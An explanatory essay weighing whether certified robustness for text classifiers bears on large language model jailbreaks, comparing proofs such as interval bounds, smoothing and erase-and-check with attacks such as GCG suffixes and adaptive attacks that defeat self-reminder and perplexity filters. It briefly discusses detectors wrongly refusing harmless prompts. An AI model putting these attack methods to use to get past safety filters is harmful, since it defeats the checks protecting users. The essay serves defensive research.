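# Does certified text robustness bear on the safety of large language models?

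## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and what a jailbreak is

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's decision stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input, such as every version of a sentence with at most two words changed. Researchers built most text certificates for small classifiers, which assign a passage one of a few labels. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, write free text instead, and people attack them with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers disagree about whether certificates are relevant to such attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreakers work under no meaningful bound, and they see little hope of principled defences. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino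 and colleagues (2023), writing mainly about image classifiers, defend robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and certification as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks keep defeating new defences.

### The guarantee

Let f be a classifier that gives a text x a label. Let B(x) be the perturbation set, meaning all the altered texts that the guarantee is to cover, with x itself among them. The classifier is locally robust at x if

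f(x') = f(x) for every x' in B(x).

A certificate is a proof of that statement for one particular x, so a certificate for one film review gives no assurance about another. The definition requires only that the label stay constant, so a classifier that labels every text "positive" meets it everywhere. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), a certification method for text, therefore also requires the label to be the true one.

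Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive, and a table of permitted synonyms lets "story" or "storyline" replace "plot", "slight" or "flimsy" replace "thin", "performance" replace "acting", and "excellent", "splendid" or "wonderful" replace "superb". Counting the original words, the perturbation set contains 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 reviews. If the attacker may change at most two words, 32 of them remain. A program can run the classifier on all 32, and if every answer is positive, the list of answers is itself a certificate. The certified radius at that input is the largest number of changes for which the proof succeeds.

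This brute-force check is infeasible for reviews of realistic length. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed at most eight substitutes for each word in film reviews from IMDB. The median review then had 10^31 variants, and the largest count was 10^271. A computer testing a billion variants a second would need roughly 300 trillion years for the median review. Certification methods are designed to prove the claim for all variants without testing each one.

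The proof's value depends on which swaps the table allows. Jia and colleagues took each word's nearest neighbours in a space that keeps antonyms far apart and represents words as vectors (lists of numbers). They then removed swaps that made the sentence too improbable. They also considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, so that no swap could have any effect. This fails because near-synonyms form chains. Following the chains put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

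### Two ways to prove it

Interval bound propagation follows the whole perturbation set through the network at once. A neural network turns each word into a vector of numbers, then computes further numbers from these vectors, layer by layer. The method replaces each number with an interval that contains every value any permitted variant could produce there. Say the first coordinate of the vector is 0.9 for "superb" and ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 for its three synonyms. The interval is then [0.6, 0.9]. If the next layer doubles this coordinate and subtracts another one, whose interval is [0.1, 0.3], the result must lie between 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 and 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. The last layer gives an interval for each label's score. If the bottom of the interval for "positive" is above the top of the interval for "negative", no permitted variant can flip the label from positive to negative.

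The method needs little more than two passes through the network, but its intervals are wider than they need to be. The figure of 0.9 above combines the lowest value of one coordinate with the highest value of the other, and perhaps no actual variant has both. This slack builds up from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues dealt with it by training their networks to keep the final bounds tight. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, also started from a tighter shape. They wanted to cover only texts with a few changed words or characters, and a plain box around those would also contain texts with every symbol changed at once. Both groups certified shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable figure for the method on BERT, a much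 deeper pre-trained language model, because the interval grows exponentially with depth.

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around a network without changing the network itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the method for images. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the network, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies only to this whole procedure, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

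Voting yields a proof because two similar inputs produce largely the same noisy copies, so their vote shares must be close. Suppose that 90 percent of a review's noisy copies are classified as positive and 10 percent as negative, and that the overlap guarantees that no permitted change can move either share by more than 30 points. Then, after any permitted change, "positive" keeps at least 60 percent of the vote and "negative" gets at most 40.

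Ye and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Adding a small random number to a word makes no sense, so they replaced each word at random with one of its neighbours in a network of synonyms. Because their procedure needs only the model's answers, it works for BERT and, in principle, for any model the user can query. Each decision requires running the model many times. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so the user estimates them from a sample, and the proof holds with a stated statistical confidence, such as 99 percent.

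### Why certificates and attacks give different numbers

Apart from the stated sampling error, both methods are what Mangal and colleagues call sound but incomplete, meaning that they cannot prove a false claim but can fail to prove a true one. A complete certifier would settle every case, but the problem is NP-complete for deep neural networks, which in practice makes complete certification infeasible for large models.

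Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate holds at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on true robustness, because inputs without a certificate may also be robust. Measured robustness is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried so far. It is an upper bound, because a better attack might break some of those inputs. If a method certifies 60 of 100 reviews and the model still labels 75 of the 100 correctly under attack, the true number of robust reviews is from 60 to 75.

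When the perturbation set is small, testing every variant can close the gap between attack results and certified bounds. Huang and colleagues take the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." and allow up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard, which gives 2,951 variants. A heuristic attack tries some of these variants, while interval bounds cover all of them and also inputs outside the set. A full search gives the exact answer, which Huang and colleagues call oracle accuracy.

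Whether attacks and certificates give upper or lower bounds depends on what one measures, though the two definitions agree in substance. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness by the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, so an attack gives a lower bound on that change and a certificate gives an upper bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also bounds the robustness of LLM defences from both sides, but there attacks give the upper bound and certificates the lower.

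All this assumes that the attack and the certificate concern the same set of inputs. Security researchers define that set in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If researchers claim that a defence withstands two changed words and someone defeats it by changing five, the claim still holds. Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break, but they would call it useful, since it may show that the defence has little practical value.

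### What TextFooler and GCG change

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms of the same part of speech until a classifier's label flips. The altered text must stay above a set score for similarity to the original, so that a human reader would still give it the original label. An example from Jia and colleagues, who used a different word-swapping attack, shows how small the change can be. A classifier correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

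Synonym certificates are meant to guard against this kind of attack, but they cover only the substitutions in their synonym table. TextFooler chooses from the 50 closest words with a similarity above 0.7, while Ye and colleagues use closely related word vectors but set the threshold for their synonym sets at 0.8, so TextFooler can pick a word their certificate doesn't cover.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) that usually looks like gibberish. The suffix is meant to make a chatbot comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) describe suffixes of only 20 tokens and note that a single suffix can work for several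 requests and on several models.

A synonym table does not cover such a suffix. Its perturbation set contains texts of the same length with similar words in the same places, while the suffix adds text and can be longer than the request it follows. Kumar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that an attack on a film-review classifier keeps its changes small to preserve the meaning for human readers. A user who types a harmful request into a chatbot only has to fool the model, so it doesn't matter that a person who saw the prompt would spot the suffix immediately.

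### From a label to a free-text answer

A classifier returns one label from a short list, so it is easy to check whether the label has changed. A generative model maps a text of any length to a probability distribution over possible responses and generates a response one token at a time. Requiring its output to stay the same is the wrong test, because two refusals may share hardly any words and both be fine, and a long answer may open with a refusal and then comply. Schwinn and colleagues add that the usual distance measures between texts, such as the number of edits, fail to capture meaning.

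Failure is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for the film review, where it means a label that differs from the one in the test set. For a jailbreak, it means a harmful response, and harmfulness has no formal definition, so researchers rely on a judge, which may be a rule, a model or a person. Early work searched the response for fixed phrases. Later work mostly uses another language model, and Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. Human judges struggle too, since someone without expertise can hardly tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

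Robustness certificates and jailbreaks differ most in what the attacker may change. Carlini and colleagues explain that research on classifiers kept to small changes because a small change presumably leaves the true class the same, so the model's answer should stay the same too. Without such a limit the problem is trivial, since anyone can make an image classifier answer "dog" by showing it a dog. A ban on harmful output is supposed to hold for every input, not just those close to a starting text, so any input is a candidate attack. Jailbreakers use role-play, persuasion, very long prompts and conversations over many turns, and they may retrain the model if they have access to its weights. Rando and colleagues observe that "every input" is still slightly too broad as a definition, because a request to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied reveals no new weakness.

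One component of an LLM system, the safety detector, does resemble the film-review classifier. It reads a prompt or a response and labels it harmful or harmless. A changed label counts as an error, so the definition of local robustness applies directly once someone has chosen a perturbation set. Kumar et al. and Chen et al. both certify detectors of this kind. Kumar et al. guarantee only that an attack of limited size cannot make a harmful prompt pass as safe. They leave the opposite error uncertified, reasoning that hardly anyone would work to have an innocent question refused. Neither certificate guarantees anything about the text the chatbot goes on to write.

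### From synonym tables to jailbreak prompts, 2019–2026

- February 2019: Cohen and colleagues publish the tight guarantee for randomized smoothing of image classifiers.
- September 2019: Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues independently release certificates for text classifiers, both by interval bound propagation. Jia and colleagues cover word swaps, and Huang and colleagues cover synonyms and typos.
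- May 2020: Ye and colleagues bring smoothing to word substitutions and certify BERT.
- 2023: Kumar and colleagues present erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt and has a safety filter inspect what remains. In the same year Robey and colleagues propose SmoothLLM, which alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and aggregates the responses.
- 2025: Chen and colleagues calculate how many tokens an attacker could replace before the verdict of a smoothed safety detector might change. In November, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revises the certificate for SmoothLLM.
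- February 2026: *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes smoothing by random deletion. It addresses a practical snag, that the system's own instructions and the chat template must stay intact while the user's text varies.
- May 2026: *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis meant to fit any smoothing-based jailbreak defence, including defences for models that outsiders can only query.

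These certificates rest on rather different assumptions. The proof of Jia and colleagues for a film review holds against any attacker who uses only the word substitutions in the table, whatever the search method. Erase-and-check comes close to that. If the filter classifies the bare request as harmful and the suffix has no more tokens than the procedure deletes, one of the shortened prompts is the bare request, and the filter catches it. SmoothLLM's original certificate needs an assumption about the attack itself, that an adversarial prompt stops working once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested this on GCG and on PAIR, an attack that works through the wording of the request, and found that success rates decline exponentially with the number of altered characters rather than dropping abruptly to zero. Its replacement assumes only that the attack fails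 with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. That is more plausible, but ε is measured on existing attacks, and a new attack that still works after more character changes would need a new measurement.

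## The case that certificates say little about jailbreaks

The sceptics' case predates the chatbots it now concerns. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who have to keep their changes too small to notice, and found none. Most research on defending image classifiers then followed what they call the standard rules, under which the attacker gets a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a fixed distance. Well over fifty recent papers at the time assumed these rules, but few described at any length a real system that someone might attack in this way.

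### Attackers who need not stay close

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for real cases of each kind.

- Changes nobody can detect. The attacker receives an input and must alter it so subtly that a person sees no difference. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case.
- Changes that preserve the content. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are in on it.
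- Inputs that look unsuspicious. People banned from a building want to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch the entrance. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real face.
- Inputs with a payload. A spammer can write any email that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that does the damage.
- Any input at all. A thief wants to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

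A jailbreaker, who starts from an empty box and has no onlooker to deceive, belongs near the end of this list.

Even where a small change would work, an attacker may have an easier option. Papers on image classifiers often mentioned a stop sign slightly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

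An attacker may not need to alter an input. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. If a classifier mislabels 2 percent of untouched reviews and a defence raises that to 6 percent, the attacker needs about 17 tries on average instead of 50. A certificate doesn't prevent this attack. The guarantee of erase-and-check, for example, covers only requests that its filter classifies as harmful, so a harmful request that the filter misses gets through without a suffix.

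Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on handwritten digits. They took a defence that nobody had yet broken under the standard rules, which allow only small changes to an image, and let the attacker make any change that left the digit recognisable. An attack that altered only the background defeated the defence on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. The defence had no certificate, but a certificate covering the same small changes would not have helped, because the altered images lay far outside that range.

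They conclude that without knowledge of the attacker's limits, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". But they exempt from this criticism earlier work on spam filters that capped the number of changes, because it gave a realistic reason for the cap. They also praise a filter designed to catch the deliberate misspellings that spammers were actually using. By that standard, a cap on the number of edited tokens in a prompt needs evidence that jailbreakers keep to it.

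Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, partly disagreed. He had helped introduce the small-change task as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 they seemed not to have, but in a footnote he defends research on small changes as basic science that may bear on security later. Certificates do resolve one problem raised in the paper, that new attacks kept refuting published robustness figures. Mangal and colleagues base part of their defence of certification on this, but the proof still assumes an attacker who follows the standard rules.

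### The argument from "never"

Rando and colleagues extend the criticism to language models in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first appeared in 2025 under another title and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. The part of their argument that bears on certificates can be set out as the following premises.

1. An image classifier's right answer depends on the image, so researchers limited the size of the change as a rough way of keeping that answer the same.
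2. A chatbot should never produce harmful content, whatever the input.
3. An attack on a chatbot therefore has no original that it must resemble, and no limit on distance separates the attacks that matter from those that don't.
4. "Harmful" has no formal definition.
5. Researchers could build certified defences for classifiers because they had an explicit account of what the attacker could change and what counted as failure.

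From this Rando and colleagues infer that there is little hope of principled defences against jailbreaks.

The lack of a formal definition of "harmful" doesn't by itself show that certificates have little bearing on jailbreaks. "Cat" and "positive review" have no formal definitions either. Researchers managed without them because a person had labeled each test input, and they assumed that every input close to it deserved the same label. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It works only if there is an original input to stay close to. Without one, somebody has to judge every response afresh, and the vagueness of "harmful" becomes a problem.

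The argument therefore depends on premise 2, that the ban on harmful output holds for every input. This premise supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rando and colleagues draw. If a chatbot must never give instructions for a bomb, it must not give them to someone who asks plainly and adds 20 tokens of gibberish. A defence that fails on such a request is inadequate, and a proof that it cannot fail there establishes part of what people want. Rando and colleagues accept that, for images, robustness to small changes was necessary but not sufficient for real robustness, and the same reasoning applies to prompts. Premise 2 does, however, remove the reason for picking one set of inputs over another. The limit on image changes had a rough rationale, and it let researchers compare defences on equal terms. They have no comparable basis for deciding whether to certify a prompt against 2 changed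 tokens or 200, or which prompts to certify around.

Premise 2 also has exceptions. Whether an output counts as a failure sometimes depends on the input, as in Rando and colleagues' own example of a request to repeat harmful text. For a safety detector it always does, because the detector classifies the prompt itself as harmful or harmless. A request for a bomb recipe is still harmful after someone appends a suffix. The argument is therefore much stronger against certificates for a chatbot's outputs than against certificates for the detector that screens its prompts.

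Rando and colleagues argue against the view that "never" in premise 2 makes the problem easier. On that view, a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier has to take the context into account, because it must call guacamole "guacamole" but must not call a cat that. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers, so no single response need be harmful. They add that some researchers hoped to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity, but that later attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images, and studies have already found weaknesses in the versions for language models.

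They sort existing defences into four groups, including external detectors and random alteration of the prompt, and go too far in claiming that none allows a formal analysis of its security. Their example of random alteration, Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM, came with a certificate, though one that depends on an assumption about the attack. Erase-and-check is a detector with a proof. A narrower criticism is still valid. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) argues that both defences lose their guarantee when the attack is not a short string that the defence can delete or scramble.

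Rando and colleagues suggest two bounded versions of the problem, one that limits jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length and one that limits them to a few changes in a sentence. They remark that the field has mostly avoided such restrictions so that it can study realistic attackers.

### When a small change alters the right answer

According to premise 1, the limit on image changes was meant to keep the right answer fixed. Two of the four authors had already shown that it did not always do so. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes that alter what a person sees but not the classifier's answer. For example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and classifiers trained for robustness still answered "3".

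They then tried this on a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 percent for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits altered within that limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers in only 60 percent of cases when a program had made the changes, and in 12 percent when people had made them by hand. The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier's answer would not change, but for many of these images it should have.

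Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that would solve this is as hard as the original task. The measure would have to place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had such a measure could classify images of digits without error by taking one labelled example of each digit and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

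The same thing happens in text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "How do I kill a process?" is an everyday question about computers, but replacing one word turns it into "How do I kill a person?" If a safety detector has a certificate at either question that covers the replacement of any one word, it must give both questions the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. A synonym table avoids this because it would not list "person" as a substitute for "process", but it also leaves out most of what an attacker might write. A limit on edits can therefore omit attacks and also include texts that should get a different label.

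### Certified and wrong

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers who work on certificates, is the broadest criticism of them. It covers certification in general, with image classifiers as its main case. The researchers object to the usual description of a certified radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. Strictly, it is a distance within which the classifier's answer does not change, and that answer may be wrong.

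Their Theorem 1 puts this formally. A certificate of size ε at an input x can belong to a correct prediction or to an incorrect one, so its existence does not reveal whether somebody has tampered with x. They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular answer with probability 0.75 every time. Say the answer is "cat", and in the remaining quarter of cases "dog". Randomized smoothing for images assigns the radius

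r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the strength of the added noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up (in practice, cautious estimates of them), and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For shares of 0.75 and 0.25 the bracket is 0.674 + 0.674, and the radius is 0.674σ. With σ = 0.5, every image gets a certificate of about 0.34, including every photograph of a dog.

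A researcher in a laboratory would notice this at once, because the test inputs come with correct labels, but an operator running the classifier on new inputs has only its answer and a radius. Cullen and colleagues concede that their point may seem obvious, and the theorem does follow almost directly from the definition of a certificate. They are criticizing a way of interpreting certificates, not disputing any proof.

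Attackers can exploit the assumption that a certified label is correct. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but smooth changes to photographs, mostly in brightness, until the classifier mislabelled the pictures and certified the wrong labels. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the wrong labels received larger certified radii on average than the labels of unaltered pictures, at every noise level tried. On the larger images of ImageNet, the wrong labels' average radius was only slightly larger at the lowest noise level, and was not larger at the two higher ones. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates remain technically correct, but warn against treating them as evidence that the label is right.

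These results also weaken the case for treating a small certified radius as a sign of tampering. Cullen and colleagues discuss this heuristic, which relies on altered inputs tending to lie near a boundary between two labels. They say it has no theoretical support, and on CIFAR-10 it would have pointed to the wrong inputs. In their view, an operator can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

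A jailbreak detector that certifies both "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts can certify a mistake. Suppose a smoothed detector labels a role-play jailbreak "harmless" and gives 95 percent of the altered copies the same label. The "harmless" verdict is then certified, but the certificate guarantees only that changing a few tokens would not correct the label. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because Kumar and colleagues certify only the verdict "harmful".

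Certificates may also help attackers directly. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Et Tu Certifications*, an earlier study of image classifiers, that an attacker who can see a model's certificates can use them to find smaller adversarial changes. They advise keeping certificates secret.

### How a guarantee shrinks

Theorem 2 concerns attackers who measure their changes differently from the certificate. Distances between images come in several kinds. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the numbers in the image. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one number. In general, for a certificate with radius r_p in the ℓp distance, an attacker who works in the ℓq distance has possible attacks at every size

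r_q > min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r_p,

where d is the number of values in the input.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. If each number lies between 0 and 1, the photograph might have a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For an attacker limited by ℓ∞ distance, p is 2 and 1/q is 0, so the factor is 1/√3072, or about 1/55. The guarantee therefore covers this attacker only up to 0.5/55, or about 0.009, which is 2.3 levels on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels. The radius is this small because tiny changes to every number add up. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 0.009 already produces a straight-line distance of 0.5.

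Rando and colleagues mention 8 levels per pixel as an example of a simple threat model from image research. Covering that would take a certified ℓ2 radius of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 certified here. Just past 2.3 levels, the certificate no longer rules out an attack, though the theorem doesn't show that one exists. The conversion loses nothing if the attacker's limit is on the sum of all the changes (the ℓ1 distance), because the minimum in the formula is then 1 and the radius stays at 0.5.

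Text certificates count changed words, characters or tokens, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but the mismatch remains. A certificate might cover the replacement of any two words, comparing the texts position by position. Adding "please" before "explain the rule to me" is a single insertion, but it changes the word in all five original positions and adds a sixth, so the certificate does not cover it.

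### Wrong inputs and misled users

Critics often conflate two complaints, that certificates cover the wrong inputs and that they mislead the people who rely on them. Gilmer, Rando and Tramèr and their colleagues mainly make the first complaint, and Theorem 2 also concerns coverage. Theorem 1 is about what users may infer, as is the criticism that Cullen and colleagues' paper is most likely to be quoted for, that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security.

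The complaint that certificates cover too few attacks is independent of the complaint that they mislead people. A certificate that covers two swapped synonyms, and is labelled as such, misleads nobody, though it is useless against someone who invents a story around a request. Even if a certificate covered every change that attackers ever make to a prompt, an operator could still wrongly take "certified" to mean that the detector's verdict is correct. The first complaint can be tested by comparing the prompts that attackers use with the perturbation set, but the second requires studying the people who use certificates.

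Cullen and colleagues base the second complaint on the language of certification and the incentives it creates. Words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest an absolute gain in security, since the proof holds whatever method the attacker uses. A company that believes its model is provably robust may see no need for other safeguards, and attackers can then exploit the gap between its assumed and actual protection. Reporting the radius may not help much, because a radius of 2 means little to someone who does not know how far apart ordinary inputs lie. Similarly, in text, two changed tokens are a large part of a five-word question but a tiny part of a ten-page prompt.

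They agree that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if not completely secure, but argue that a guarantee is likely to draw attention away from other protective measures and make developers complacent. To the objection that certificates are currently a matter for technical users, they reply that people without technical training also make decisions about these systems and may overestimate what a certificate means.

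This answer shifts the dispute from mathematics to how users behave. A certificate would leave a system worse off only if users dropped safeguards that protected it more than the certificate does, and Cullen and colleagues cite no study of certificate users showing that this happens. They rely on an analogy with differential privacy, a technique that protects individuals by adding noise to statistics. Critics in that field have long worried about "privacy theatre", and researchers have begun to study how people understand the promises made to them. Cullen and colleagues call for similar work on certificates, and until someone does it, the charge remains plausible but unproven.

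Some recent papers on language models have titles that could mislead readers about how much is guaranteed. The title *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* has no qualification, and the title of a May 2026 paper describes its defence as "guaranteed". The text of the first paper soon explains that the guarantee holds "within a defined perturbation budget", so a specialist is unlikely to be misled, but someone choosing a product by its description might be.

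SmoothLLM is a more troubling case because the problem is in the certificate's assumption, not its label. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* describes the certificate as the first formal one against jailbreaks, but neither GCG nor PAIR met the condition it depends on. A user who read the original theorem correctly and knew exactly how many characters it covers could still expect too much from it.

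## The case that certificates matter for language model safety

Mangal and colleagues defend certification but concede several points to sceptics. They accept that developers keep deploying models that small changes can fool, and that few use certified defences. They also accept that the usual threat model is unrealistic, both because real attackers go beyond small changes and because it lets the attacker set every value in the input, which somebody standing in front of a camera cannot do. They cite GCG's suffixes as a sign that the problem extends to chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, one of the eight authors, also co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG.

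They still think certification is worthwhile, for four reasons. A secure model should at least resist small changes to its input. Only a proof still holds when new attacks appear. Nobody can formally define similarity of meaning, so a narrow set of inputs that can be defined exactly is better than a broad one that can't. Models that resist small changes also tend to be better in other ways.

### The least one can ask

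The minimum-requirement argument is mostly logic. If an attacker can make small changes to the input, among other things, then a model that fails under small changes also fails against that attacker. Carlini and colleagues are a little more cautious. They think a lack of robustness to small changes almost certainly implies a lack of robustness under more realistic assumptions, but not the other way round. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image models, likewise calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

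The inference holds only if a realistic attacker can make the small changes. This is sometimes false for images, because a person in a disguise cannot control individual pixels. A chatbot user types every character of the prompt, so the argument applies rather well to prompts, perhaps better than it does to some uses of image classifiers.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that a meaningless, tiny change that flips a label should worry even people who never expect that particular change, because it is evidence that the model relies on features people would not accept as reasons for its answer. They call this a lack of conceptual soundness. They imagine an image classifier that labels a cat "dog" because the picture contains a tennis ball, which the classifier has learned to associate with dogs.

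In a detector of harmful prompts, the tennis ball might be the word "kill". *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) mentions harmless prompts about killing a computer process, which a detector may flag if it relies too heavily on alarming words. The paper's detector wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built to catch this error. A certificate against added suffixes would not expose a detector that simply reacts to "kill". A suffix leaves the word in place, so the detector would pass with an unlimited radius.

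A more awkward problem for the defenders is that the informative result is a model falling short of the minimum, which an incomplete certifier cannot establish. Somebody has to find an attack. Chen and colleagues found clear failures this way, without a certificate, in three open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When they appended 20 adversarial tokens to each of 50 harmful requests, none of the undefended models refused any request.

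A certificate can show only that a model withstands small changes, which both camps agree proves little about safety. The argument therefore supports attacking models with small changes more directly than it supports certifying them. Certification still has one use, because anyone who claims that a system is safe must eventually show that it meets the necessary conditions, and a series of failed attacks cannot show that.

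Failure under a small change is also informative only if the change doesn't alter the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request harmless, for example by adding "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous". A detector that then labels the request "harmless" is arguably correct, but a certificate against all 20-token suffixes would require it to keep the label "harmful".

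Training a model to meet the minimum can also make it too insensitive to changes in meaning. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to small changes that do alter the right answer. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) studies this trade-off in language classifiers, including one trained with Ye and colleagues' method. It calls a model fickle if its label changes when the meaning has not, and obstinate if its label stays the same when the meaning has changed. Obstinacy in a detector that certifies only the verdict "harmful" leads to harmless questions being refused, which is a nuisance, but in one that also certifies "harmless" it may let a dangerous request through.

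Some researchers now test whether models respond consistently to paraphrases, which are closer than token swaps to what people write. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups about 10,000 prompts by near-equivalent wording to find cases where a model accepts one harmless phrasing and refuses another. It deliberately uses borderline prompts, with automatic safety scores between 0.30 and 0.70. Inconsistent responses to these prompts alone are weak evidence that rewording would get a plainly harmful request through.

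### Outlasting the next attack

The second argument has the longest history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most with success rates above 90 percent. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Chen and colleagues show that a defence can look strong when the attack was not optimised against it. They tested self-reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt. Llama-2 with self-reminder refused all 50 requests when the attack suffixes were optimised against the undefended model, but none when they were optimised against the defended system.

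They then weakened their own attack to see which parts mattered. The target was Llama-3 behind a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. With 100 search steps, the full attack succeeded in 88 percent of trials. When the search ignored the filter, success fell to 8 percent. When the search and the running system split the text into tokens slightly differently, it fell to 9.3 percent. Evaluators who overlooked the token mismatch would have measured about 91 percent robustness for a defence that the full attack, given 500 steps, broke in 99.3 percent of trials.

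Most recent papers on jailbreak certificates give this unreliability as their reason for wanting proofs. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that heuristic defences carry no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who know how they work. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* makes the same argument, though it lists GCG, which is an attack, among the defences that jailbreaks bypass. Chen and colleagues give two reasons, both taken from earlier work by Carlini and others. The first is that worst-case robustness is the strongest assurance available within a stated threat model, and the second is that studying it reveals something about the network that does not depend on how good today's attacks are.

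Mangal and colleagues state what the proof guarantees in two theorems. The first concerns a model tested before release. If the model is correct and certified at radius ε on 60 percent of the inputs it will receive, no attacker limited to changes of size ε can push its accuracy below 60 percent. In practice, developers would estimate the 60 percent from a test set. The theorem assumes that inputs with different right answers are at least 2ε apart. They cite evidence that this holds for standard image datasets. The assumption fails for text such as the questions about killing a process and killing a person, which differ by one word.

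The second theorem shows that if a deployed model checks each input and answers only when it can certify the result, no input it answers is an adversarial example. This is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' proof that a certificate does not reveal tampering, because Mangal and colleagues define an adversarial example by comparison with an original. If an attacker changed an original by at most ε, the original lies within the certified radius and gets the same label, so the attacker gained nothing by the change. That label may have been wrong all along. The theorem also does not cover a jailbreaker who wrote the prompt from scratch or changed an original by more than ε.

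Defenders therefore have to concede that a certificate ends the cycle only for attacks inside the perturbation set. For those attacks, nobody has to rerun the evaluation when a better search algorithm appears.

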